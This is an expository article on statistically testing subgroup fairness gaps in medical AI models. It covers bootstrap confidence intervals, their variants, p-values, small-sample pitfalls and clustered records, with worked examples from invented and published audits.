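# Statistical Testing of Subgroup Fairness Gaps in Medical AI: Bootstrap Intervals, Rank-Sum Tests and Small Samples

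## What a fairness gap is and why it is uncertain

A fairness audit of a medical AI model compares how well the model works for different groups of patients. The model might read chest X-rays or estimate which hospital patients are likely to die within a year. The auditor divides test patients whose true condition is on record into subgroups by an attribute such as sex, age band or race, or by a combination of attributes. The auditor then computes a performance measure for each subgroup, and the fairness gap is the difference between two subgroups' values.

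Overall performance is a poor substitute for this work, because a small subgroup hardly moves it. Take sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If the overall sensitivity is $S$ and a subgroup supplies a share $x$ of the cases, the subgroup's own sensitivity can be as low as $1 - (1 - S)/x$, which happens when every missed case belongs to it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, applied this formula to radiology software. Asian patients made up about 14% of the typical study cohort. A product with an overall sensitivity of 90% could therefore have a sensitivity of 29% in Asian patients, and at 85% overall it could miss every Asian patient with the disease. (The calculation uses shares of patients, which equal shares of cases only if the disease is equally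 common in all groups.)

When a subgroup is small enough to have little effect on the average, the model's performance in it is also hard to measure. In an invented audit, a model detects 204 of 240 cases in the majority group, a sensitivity of 0.85, and 14 of 20 cases in a small group, a sensitivity of 0.70. The gap is a seemingly serious 0.15, but it would be zero if the model had detected three more cases in the small group, since 17 of 20 is also 0.85.

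### The measures that audits compare

Most medical models give each patient a score and flag the patient if the score passes a threshold. Each patient then falls into one of four cells: true positive (TP, flagged and ill), false negative (FN, ill but not flagged), false positive (FP, flagged but not ill) or true negative (TN, neither flagged nor ill). Most of the common measures are ratios of these counts.

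| Measure | Definition | What distorts a comparison between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Neither disease frequency nor group size |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Neither |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity | Neither |
| AUROC | Probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it | Neither |
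| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Disease frequency |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | Disease frequency |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency | Group size |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's scores rank patients. It needs no threshold, so it can disagree with measures that do. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in a paper describing their subgroup analysis software *meval*, trained a chest X-ray model and compared racial groups on the label "No finding". Specificity differed significantly between the groups but AUROC did not, and an audit of AUROC alone would have missed the gap. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the common threshold fell at different points in the rankings, so in some groups the model declared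 more of the sick patients healthy.

Precision is the measure most likely to mislead. It depends on sensitivity and FPR, but also on the frequency $\pi$ of the disease in the group:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)}$$

Precision can differ between subgroups even when the model makes errors at the same rates in both. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 in each subgroup, precision is 0.68 if 20% of the subgroup has the disease and 0.31 if 5% does, a gap of 0.37. Measures built on precision, such as the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, also depend on disease frequency. Accuracy can too. In a test on skin lesion images, Sutariya and Petersen found significant accuracy differences between subgroups that mostly followed disease frequency, but no significant differences in AUROC.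 Low precision can still matter to a clinic, since it means many false alarms for each true one, but it is weak evidence that the model treats the groups differently.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an auditor sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of cases, and averages these differences, weighting by bin size. Because the differences are absolute, chance deviations upward and downward add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and predicts a 30% risk for everyone in a bin. The expected absolute difference is about 0.008 if the bin holds 2,000 patients and about 0.08 if it holds 20. A small subgroup therefore tends to look worse calibrated than a large one even when the model is perfectly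 calibrated for both, which is why Sutariya and Petersen use a corrected calibration measure.

### Which groups to subtract

An auditor can subtract one subgroup's value from another's, as in the invented audit. Two subgroups form only one pair, but ten form 45, and each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive, which is a gap declared where the population has none. Comparing each subgroup with all other patients takes only ten comparisons. It is also better than comparing each subgroup with the overall figure, which understates the gap because it includes the subgroup itself. In the invented audit, the overall sensitivity is 218 of 260, or 0.84, and using it shrinks the gap only from 0.15 to 0.14.

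When a subgroup is defined by a combination of attributes, "all other patients" can mean more than one thing. Sutariya and Petersen compare the subgroup with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, leaving out younger men and older women. This makes the contrast sharper, but it measures a different gap from a comparison with everyone else, so an audit report should state which comparison it used. Some audits report the best-worst gap, which is the highest subgroup value minus the lowest. This gap cannot be negative and needs separate treatment.

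### The standard error and the interval

The 20 cases in the small group are a sample. Another 20 patients from the same population could have given a different count, even with the same model and the same true sensitivity. This sampling variation is larger than one might expect. If the model's true sensitivity in the small group were 0.85, the same as in the majority group, it would still detect 14 or fewer of 20 cases about 7% of the time.

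The standard error measures the typical size of such variation. For a proportion $p$ observed in $n$ cases, the estimated variance is $p(1-p)/n$. When two groups are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, and the standard error is its square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{240} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20}} = \sqrt{0.00053 + 0.01050} \approx 0.105$$

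The small group contributes 95% of the variance of the estimated gap. Adding 20 cases to that group would lower the standard error from 0.105 to 0.076, while adding 240 majority cases would lower it only to 0.104.

The $n$ in this formula counts only patients with the condition, because patients without it are used to estimate the FPR, not sensitivity. If one patient in ten has the disease, the 20 cases come from a subgroup of about 200, and reporting the subgroup size as 200 makes the sensitivity estimate look much more certain than it is. Walston and colleagues give the example of a tuberculosis study with 1,232 patients, of whom only 132 had the disease. They calculated that comparing the sexes required about 140 cases of each sex, which at a frequency of 10% means about 1,400 patients of each.

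A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The procedure behind a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$0.15 \pm 1.96 \times 0.105 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -0.06 \text{ to } 0.36$$

The data are therefore consistent with a model that does slightly better in the small group, and also with one whose sensitivity there is 36 percentage points lower. The formula gives a first approximation. It assumes that the estimate follows a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful with 20 cases, and its coverage (how often such intervals contain the true value) can fall short of 95%. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the observed data.

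### P-value, significance and power

A p-value is another way to express this uncertainty. It is the probability of observing a gap at least as large as the one in the data, in either direction, if the population has no gap. The observed gap of 0.15 is 1.43 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. (The p-value and the gap are equal here by coincidence.) An auditor fixes a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and calls the gap significant if the p-value falls below it. This gap is not significant, which is consistent with the interval containing zero.

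This p-value is only a rough estimate. A textbook variant of the test pools both groups to estimate the standard error, because they would share one sensitivity if there were no gap. It gives a p-value of 0.08 from the same counts. The two results differ by a factor of almost two because both formulas rely on an approximation meant for larger samples.

The significance level limits false positives, while power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given true size. If the true gap is 0.15, the standard error is 0.105 and the significance level is 0.05, the power is about 0.30. About seven in ten audits of this size would therefore give a non-significant result even though the gap is real, so such a result is only weak evidence that the model is fair.

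### Errors that no interval covers

The standard error accounts only for chance in which patients entered the sample. It assumes the data are otherwise correct, as do the more refined intervals and tests that replace the simple formula.

Wrong labels are one such problem. If two of the six patients whom the model "missed" in the small group never had the disease, the model actually found 14 of 18 cases, its sensitivity is 0.78, and the gap is half as large. If such errors are more common in one group, for example because its patients get fewer follow-up tests, a larger sample will have the same distortion and a narrower interval.

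Confounding occurs when a difference between the groups other than the attribute under study produces the gap. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns in draft guidance that data from different patient groups often come from different clinical sites. If most of the small group's cases came from a clinic with an old scanner, the scanner may have caused the gap of 0.15. Disease severity can also produce a gap if one group has more early disease, which is harder to detect. The gap can still harm patients in either case, but each cause needs a different fix.

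The third omission is variation between training runs. A developer who trains the same design twice on the same data, with different random starting values, gets two models with different predictions for some patients and different fairness gaps. The interval from −0.06 to 0.36 applies to only one trained model. Showing that a training method causes or removes unfairness requires testing several trained models, however many patients are in the test set.

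### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, announced in January 2025, covers what manufacturers should submit when seeking to market an AI device. The FDA writes, "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." It asks for a subgroup analysis plan that generally includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, and a way to handle multiple comparisons that is chosen in advance. It also asks for a description of the uncertainty in the reference standard (the labels).

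The guidance is much less strict about sample size. To make a specific performance claim about a subgroup, a manufacturer needs a statistically significant result from a subgroup large enough to give adequate power. Without such a claim, the manufacturer has no power requirement to meet and need only try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup". A device could meet that recommendation with 20 cases in a subgroup and an interval as wide as the one above.

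The text is non-binding and was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's B-list, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the fiscal 2027 list moved the final version to the top priorities.

Journals and research groups have their own guidelines. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, counted at least 15 for predictive models. Recurring items include confidence intervals (or another measure of variability) and subgroup analyses, but published studies often omit such items. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the reporting guidance for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning.

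### A real audit: advance care planning

Lu and colleagues also carried out an audit, at Stanford, and its tables are typical of such work. They examined two models that predict death within a year, one made by the company Epic as part of the hospital's record system and the other built by Stanford. Clinicians use the predictions to choose patients for advance care planning, which means conversations about the care a patient wants near the end of life. Waiting for actual deaths would have taken too long, so the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care) and counted "no" as a positive label.

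For each subgroup the audit lists counts, sensitivity, specificity, precision and a calibration ratio, with 95% intervals. The intervals for the first three measures come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. These are the sensitivities of the Epic model among cancer inpatients:

| Patients | Flagged / positive labels | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 / 105 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
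| Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" | 2 / 22 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| The men among them | 0 / 13 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| The women among them | 2 / 9 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.44 |

A sensitivity of −0.05 is impossible, and the interval for the men is even more misleading because it suggests certainty. If the model's true sensitivity in these men were 0.20, it would still miss all 13 about one time in twenty. The bootstrap cannot capture this uncertainty because every resample from 13 misses consists of 13 misses. For the frequency of positive labels, the auditors used a different method that works even when the count is zero. In primary care, 0 positive labels among 27 patients in their twenties gave an interval from 0 to 0.13.

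Lu and colleagues judged whether a subgroup differed by checking whether its interval overlapped with the overall one. This rule is stricter than an interval for the gap itself because it adds the two standard errors, whereas the correct formula adds their squares. In the invented audit, a gap would have to exceed 0.25 to count as a difference under the overlap check, compared with 0.21 under the simple interval. The Hispanic patients can also be compared with everyone else using the published counts. The model flagged 26 of the 83 other positive patients, or 0.31, so the gap is 0.22, with a simple interval from 0.07 to 0.38. This is real evidence of a gap, but it is weaker than the interval suggests because the subgroup was one of many in the tables, only two of its patients were flagged, and some patients entered the data more than once after readmission.

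The auditors also note that the low sensitivity may reflect either the model or the clinicians' answers used as labels. They cite a review of 16 studies in which the surprise question's sensitivity, checked against actual deaths, ranged from 12% to 93%. Positive labels were about as common among the Hispanic cancer patients as in the whole cohort (0.73 against 0.70). This reassured the auditors, but similar frequencies do not show that clinicians picked the right patients in both groups.

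Precision gaps in the same audit can be misleading because precision depends on how common positive labels are. Among general medical inpatients, the Stanford model had a precision of 0.80 overall and 0.29 (2 of 7 flagged patients) for Hispanic or Latino patients with race "Other", a difference that the auditors report as significant. Only 16% of patients in that subgroup had positive labels, compared with 44% overall. At 16%, a model with the overall sensitivity and FPR would have a precision of about 0.49, so the lower frequency of positive labels can explain more than half of the drop without any difference in error rates.

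Lu and colleagues treated any result based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive. This rules out the result for women in the table, and only the result for the 13 men meets the threshold. They had chosen the study's size to assess calibration in the whole cohort, and by their calculation 19 cancer patients were enough for that. Of the five staff members who answered a survey about the cancer results, two mentioned the small sample, and one of them wondered whether the signals by age and race were "in part limited by low power".

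## Bootstrap confidence intervals for a gap

The simple interval for the hypothetical audit, −0.06 to 0.36, came from a formula for the standard error of a proportion. AUROC, the F1 score and calibration error have no formula as convenient. The bootstrap, invented by the statistician Bradley Efron, uses simulation instead. It treats the test patients as a stand-in for the population, draws new test sets from them, and records how much the gap varies across those sets.

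### The algorithm

For two separate groups the procedure has five steps. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the same two-sample form.

1. Keep the trained model fixed, and store its prediction for every test patient along with the patient's true condition and group.
2. From the first group, draw as many patients as the group contains, with replacement, so that a patient can turn up several times or not at all. Do the same, independently, in the second group.
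3. Compute the measure in each drawn group and subtract. The result is one resampled gap, $d^*$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the resampled gaps. The 95% interval runs from the value with 2.5% of them below it to the value with 2.5% above it.

The bootstrap does not retrain the model, so computing the interval usually takes seconds. It resamples patients rather than images, which matters when some patients contribute several images.

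In the invented audit, only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so each resample has 240 cases from the majority and 20 from the small group. One resample might contain 201 detected cases in the majority and 12 in the small group, for a gap of 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. The next might contain 207 and 16, for a gap of 0.06. A resample of 20 contains about 13 different patients on average, and the rest are repeats.

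For sensitivity, we can calculate the result of infinitely many resamples directly, because the number of detected cases in a resample follows a binomial distribution, with probability 0.85 in one group and 0.70 in the other. The middle 95% of the resampled gaps runs from −0.05 to 0.36, and their standard deviation is 0.105, the same as the formula gave.

So for a gap in sensitivity, the bootstrap interval is almost the same as the simple one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also reports that the two coincide for moderate and large subgroups. The bootstrap is useful when a measure has no easy formula for its interval, since steps 1 to 5 stay the same whatever the auditor computes in step 3.

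### Why the interval belongs on the difference

Many audits bootstrap each group separately, report two intervals, and call the groups different only if the intervals do not overlap. The Stanford audit used this check. It is stricter than an interval for the difference, by an amount that depends on the two standard errors. If they are equal, separate 95% intervals do not overlap only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors of one group, while an interval for the difference excludes zero from 2.77 onwards. With no true gap, the separate intervals would then fail to overlap about 0.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The stricter rule also misses more of the real gaps that the audit is meant to find.

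Simulations are consistent with this arithmetic. In a typical set of 10,000 comparisons in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of overlap rules in ecology, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to matching a test at 0.05, but that level is right only when the standard errors are similar. In the invented audit, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group, so the matching level would be about 90%. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists inferring "not significant" from overlap among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

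Separate intervals also fail when the groups share patients. If an auditor compares a subgroup with the whole cohort, each patient in the subgroup affects both values. The auditor should then resample the whole cohort, compute both values on each resample and subtract one from the other, so that the shared variation cancels.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Step 5 above gives the percentile interval. Two other common types use the same resampled gaps but read them differently. Write $d$ for the observed gap and $q_\alpha$ for the value that a share $\alpha$ of the resampled gaps fall below. The percentile and basic intervals at the 95% level are:

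$$\text{percentile: } [\,q_{0.025},\; q_{0.975}\,] \qquad\qquad \text{basic: } [\,2d - q_{0.975},\; 2d - q_{0.025}\,]$$

The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected about $d$. It assumes that resampled gaps scatter around the observed gap as observed gaps scatter around the true one. If resamples often land far above $d$, then $d$ may lie far above the true gap, so the interval extends further below $d$. This works when the estimate has a constant bias. It is unreliable when the scatter depends on the true value, as it does for a proportion, and Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

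The Stanford audit appears to use a basic bootstrap interval, which reflects the percentile interval about the estimate. For 2 flagged patients among 22 positive labels, a sensitivity of 0.09, Lu and colleagues reported an interval from −0.05 to 0.18. The percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.23, and reflecting it about 0.09 gives exactly the published numbers. A percentile interval can't extend below 0 or above 1, because the sensitivity in every resample lies within that range.

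The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval goes back to the percentile idea but shifts the two points at which it reads the sorted gaps:

$$\text{BCa: } [\,q_{\alpha_1},\; q_{\alpha_2}\,], \qquad \alpha_{1,2} = \Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 \mp 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 \mp 1.96)}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the minus sign belongs to $\alpha_1$. The bias constant $z_0$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the share of resampled gaps at or below $d$, and it is zero if exactly half of them are. The acceleration $a$ corrects for skewness, which includes the tendency of the scatter to grow or shrink with the true value. To find it, the auditor leaves out one patient at a time, recomputes the gap each time as $d_{(i)}$, and takes

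$$a = \frac{\sum_i (\bar d - d_{(i)})^3}{6\left[\sum_i (\bar d - d_{(i)})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the leave-one-out gaps. The resamples play no part in $a$, and for that reason some people find the method "unbootstraplike", a remark that *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) repeats from an older review. If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the formula returns 0.025 and 0.975 and the BCa interval equals the percentile interval.

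In the invented audit, 51.9% of resampled gaps are at or below 0.15, so $z_0$ is 0.05. With $a$ equal to 0.03, the endpoints of the BCa interval are the 3.9th and 98.6th percentiles of the resampled gaps.

| Interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Percentile | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Basic | −0.06 | 0.35 |
| BCa | −0.03 | 0.39 |

The interval types differ because the resampled gaps have a slightly longer tail on the right. The small group's sensitivity of 0.70 can fall further than it can rise, and a fall widens the gap. The percentile interval extends further above $d$ than below it, the basic interval does the reverse, and the BCa interval is shifted further right than the percentile interval. All of them would agree if the resamples were symmetric and centred on $d$. The choice doesn't change any conclusion here, but in an audit where the lower end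 is near zero, it could determine whether the interval includes zero. The auditor should therefore pick the type before seeing the results.

Experiments can help decide which type to use. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested all three on medical imaging models. For each of 12 classification tasks, they fitted a smooth distribution to the outputs of each of 19 models and treated it as the true population. They did the equivalent for outlining organs and tumours. They then sampled up to 10,000 test sets of each size, computed an interval from each, and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

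The basic interval had the worst coverage in the great majority of settings, and the percentile interval was the most robust. BCa did better than the percentile interval for AUROC and F1 in small samples, but its coverage for a median fell as the sample grew. BCa estimates its acceleration term by leaving out one patient at a time, which barely moves a median, so the term becomes meaningless. This matters because BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library. For accuracy with only 10 test cases, coverage was about 91% for the percentile interval and 88% for BCa.

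These results concern one measure on one test set, not a difference between groups, so they apply to gaps only by analogy. For a gap in sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, the percentile interval is a defensible default and BCa is a reasonable alternative. Neither is trustworthy when a subgroup has only a handful of cases. The fairness-testing procedure in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) replaces such intervals with a Bayesian method when any cell count is below 10.

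### How many resamples

A bootstrap with $r$ resamples has some simulation noise. If the true share of resampled gaps beyond some point is $p$, the simulated share has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$. In the invented audit, 7.6% of resampled gaps are at or below zero. With 1,000 resamples, two auditors with the same data could easily report 6% and 9%. With 10,000 resamples, nearly all runs fall between 7.1% and 8.1%.

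Hesterberg wants enough resamples that, with 95% probability, each nominal 2.5% tail of a 95% interval really holds between 2.25% and 2.75%. Solving $1.96\sqrt{0.025 \times 0.975 / r} \le 0.0025$ for the number of resamples, $r$, gives about 15,000. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline. In 1993, when computing was expensive, Efron thought 1,000 enough for intervals. SciPy's default is 9,999, which makes the usual percentiles fall on actual resamples rather than between two of them.

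More resamples do not make the interval narrower. As $r$ grows, the ends of the percentile interval settle at −0.05 and 0.36, because every resample reuses the same 14 detected and 6 missed patients. Narrowing the interval requires data from new patients. For the same reason, the resampled gaps are not 10,000 observations, and an auditor who treats them as such in a rank test can make the p-value arbitrarily small by drawing more resamples.

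Resampling also causes a small error in the opposite direction by understating the spread. For a mean, it does so by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or about 2.5% with 20 cases. Drawing $n-1$ patients from a group of $n$ in each resample removes this error.

### Drawing within groups and outcome classes

The algorithm above draws within each group, which keeps the group sizes fixed. An alternative is to draw from the whole test set and let the sizes vary. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this when it examines many overlapping subgroups at once, because drawing each subgroup separately would lose the dependence between them. For two separate groups, Hesterberg's rule is to sample the way the data arose but hold fixed whatever the auditor already knows, including how many patients each group has. An audit with 20 cases should therefore draw 20 cases in every resample,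 so that the interval reflects the uncertainty at that sample size.

Suppose the 20 cases belong to a subgroup of 200 patients. If the auditor draws 200 patients from it with replacement, regardless of diagnosis, the sample will usually contain between 12 and 28 cases. Drawing cases and non-cases separately keeps the number of cases at 20. With this many cases, the choice makes little difference, because the varying count raises the standard error of the subgroup's sensitivity by only two or three percent.

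The resampling method matters more when cases are scarce. If a subgroup has $k$ cases, a resample drawn without regard to diagnosis contains none of them with probability roughly $e^{-k}$, or 5% for three cases and 37% for one. Sensitivity in such a resample is undefined (0/0). Some software returns zero, which the audit then treats as if the model had missed every case. Other software returns a missing value, which a carelessly written script drops without warning.

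Stratifying by outcome (drawing cases and non-cases separately) prevents this for sensitivity, FPR and AUROC, which are all defined given the true condition. The other workable remedy is to discard each empty resample, draw again, and report how often this happened. If more than a few resamples are empty, the subgroup is too small for the bootstrap, since the remaining resamples contain one or two patients repeated several times.

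Precision needs different treatment, because stratifying by outcome fixes the disease frequency at its observed value, and the interval then omits the uncertainty in that frequency. An auditor who wants to know how precision would vary among new patients should resample patients within the group without regard to diagnosis. Stratification is right if the study's designers chose the number of cases, for instance 100 scans with tumours and 100 without. Even then, precision can be undefined because a resample may contain no flagged patients.

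### One-sided p-values from resampled gaps

Auditors often ask whether the model does worse in a particular group, which is a one-sided question. A common answer is the share of resampled gaps at or below zero. With a correction that counts the observed data as one more resample, so that the p-value can never be exactly zero, it is:

$$p_{\text{share}} = \frac{1 + \#\{d^* \le 0\}}{r+1}$$

In the invented audit this gives 0.076. The number is convenient but is not strictly a p-value, because the resamples come from a simulated population with a gap of 0.15 rather than the population with no gap that a p-value requires.

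Recentring deals with this objection. The auditor subtracts $d$ from every resampled gap, so that the values scatter around zero, and counts how many are at least as large as the observed gap:

$$p_{\text{recentred}} = \frac{1 + \#\{d^* - d \ge d\}}{r+1}$$

The recentred p-value is the share of resampled gaps at or above $2d = 0.30$, which is 0.085. The two p-values agree when the resampled gaps are symmetric around $d$, because zero and $2d$ are equally far from $d$. They differ when the distribution is skewed. If the model had detected 6 of 10 cases in the small group, the gap would be 0.25, the share of resampled gaps at or below zero would be 0.049, and the recentred p-value would be 0.056. Only the share at or below zero would then fall below a significance level of 0.05.

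Each p-value corresponds to an interval. The share of bootstrap gaps at or below zero is under 0.025 when the 95% percentile interval lies above zero, and the recentred p-value is under 0.025 when the 95% basic interval does. For a one-sided test at 0.05, the matching interval is the 90% one. Recentring has the better logic, but it shares the basic interval's weakness with skewed data.

Both methods also use too large a scatter for the small group. They take it from the observed sensitivity of 0.70, but without a gap the sensitivity would be about 0.84 and the scatter smaller. A bootstrap that assumes no gap would draw both groups from the pooled 218 detected and 42 missed cases, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. Hesterberg calls bootstrap testing relatively undeveloped and prefers a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, for comparing two samples. A bootstrap p-value near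 the significance level should therefore not be the only basis for deciding whether there is a gap.

### Mortality prediction in intensive care

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) audited their model for predicting which intensive care patients will die in hospital. The model uses data from the first 48 hours after admission to a US unit. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity. For each pair of groups, they drew 1,000 resamples, subtracted one group's area from the other's in each resample, and called the difference significant if fewer than 5% of the resampled differences were at or below zero.

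| Group | Deaths / test patients | Mean area over resamples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 253 / 2,229 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Black | 24 / 270 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 8 / 106 | 0.76 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Asian | 9 / 61 | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.94 |

The test showed that the model did significantly better for White than for Black patients. It showed no significant difference between men and women, Hispanic and White patients, or White and Asian patients. The intervals for White and Black patients overlap, but for the reasons given above, this does not contradict the test result.

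The finding is nonetheless borderline. The widths of the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.11 for the gap of 0.17, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05 and a two-sided 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.38. These figures are approximate because they assume normal distributions, and Roller and colleagues report no p-value to compare them with. If the p-value is that close to 0.05, a different random seed could have changed whether the gap was significant with 1,000 resamples.

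The one-sided test is another reason for doubt, because its false positive rate is 5% only if the auditor fixes the direction beforehand. If the auditor looks at the scores first and then tests in the direction of the observed gap, the rate is 10%. In all four pairs, Roller and colleagues name the group with the higher area first. That may only be how they wrote up the results, but they do not say when they chose the directions.

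Different death rates also account for some of the gap. Among the test patients, 11.4% of White patients died, compared with 8.9% of Black patients, and precision depends on that rate. At a threshold where precision is 0.60 for White patients, the same sensitivity and FPR would give 0.53 for Black patients. The AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate, was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Roller and colleagues note that their measure is sensitive to class imbalance, but their test compares the areas without adjusting for it. Their significant result could therefore come from the model ranking Black patients less well, from the lower death rate among them, or from both.

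They also write that the bootstrap "mitigates concerns about spurious variation in small subgroups". This is true in one respect. The area for Hispanic patients was the highest of any group, and without an interval a reader might conclude that the model serves them best. The interval, from 0.43 to 0.99, is too wide to support that conclusion.

The interval may still be wrong, because every Hispanic resample draws on the same eight deaths and includes about five of them on average. If those eight patients happened to be unusually easy to recognise, all 1,000 resamples would draw on the same easy cases. If the model had scored all eight above every survivor, the interval would have zero width, like the one for the 13 men in the Stanford audit. As Hesterberg writes, "Bootstrapping does not overcome the weakness of small samples". The bootstrap estimates uncertainty reasonably well for White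 patients, who had 253 deaths, though a simpler method might have worked there too. It is much less reliable for the groups that prompted the concern, which had only eight or nine deaths each.

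## Choosing what to resample when records are not independent

The bootstrap described so far draws patients who each contribute one result. Many test sets hold several records per patient, such as X-rays from one hospital stay, repeat visits, or a risk score that a model recalculates every hour. If the model misses a tumour on one image, it will often miss it on the patient's next image, because the tumour, the body and often the scanner are the same. The second image therefore adds less information than an image of a new patient. An auditor who counts every image as a separate patient gets intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small.

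### The design effect

Let each patient contribute $m$ records, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two records of the same patient have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the patient's average is a sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent records would give $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

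Suppose the 20 cases in the small group of the invented audit are four images from each of five patients. The model detects the disease in 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0 of each patient's images, so sensitivity is still 0.70. The within-patient correlation is about 0.5, which gives a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 images carry as much information as 8 independent ones. If the majority's 240 images are clustered in the same way, the standard error of the gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.5}$, from 0.105 to 0.166, and the simple interval widens from [−0.06, 0.36] to [−0.18, 0.48].

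The relevant correlation, $\rho$, is between the model's results (detected or missed) on the same patient's records, so it can differ between models and between measures. The records from one patient never carry more information than $1/\rho$ independent records, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.3, the 240 hourly predictions from a ten-day stay carry as much information as 3.3 independent predictions.

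The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of records. If the numbers vary, $m$ should be $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of records from patient $i$. This gives more weight to patients with many records. If ten patients have one image each and an eleventh has ten, the plain average is 1.8 images per patient and the weighted average is 5.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.25 with the weighted average and 1.4 with the plain one.

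### Drawing whole patients

An auditor can avoid estimating $\rho$ by drawing patients with replacement and taking all of each drawn patient's records. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes this procedure, the cluster bootstrap, for AUROC. A patient's records enter or leave a resample together, so each resample has the same within-patient correlation as the data. The number of images varies between resamples.

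In the example with five patients, resampling by patient leaves out the patient with four missed images in 33% of resamples, and sensitivity in those resamples is at least 0.75. The same patient appears two or more times in 26% of resamples, where sensitivity is at most 0.60. The standard error of the small group's sensitivity is 0.164, close to the value expected from the design effect. Resampling individual images instead would give a standard error of 0.102.

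Some researchers add a second stage that resamples the records within each drawn patient, as in *Sustained IFN signaling is associated with delayed development of SARS-CoV-2-specific immunity*. In the example, this raises the standard error to 0.175, because differences between a patient's images already affect the patient's average and the second stage counts them again. According to *ClusterBootstrap*, which introduces an R package for the method, resampling should reflect how the data arose. Most medical test sets are built by selecting patients and then including whatever images those patients have, so resampling only the patients fits these test sets.

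The cluster bootstrap needs enough patients, no matter how many images each one has. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common version is valid only when there are many clusters. With five patients, even the simple shrinkage described earlier, $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, makes the standard error 11% too small. The problem eases fairly quickly as the number of patients grows. In simulations in *Nonparametric analysis of nonhomogeneous multistate processes with clustered observations*, with 10 to 30 observations per cluster, 95% cluster bootstrap intervals had 93.5% coverage with 20 clusters and 94.4% with 80. Intervals that ignored the clustering had 84% coverage in both settings, because they were too narrow by the same factor at every sample size.

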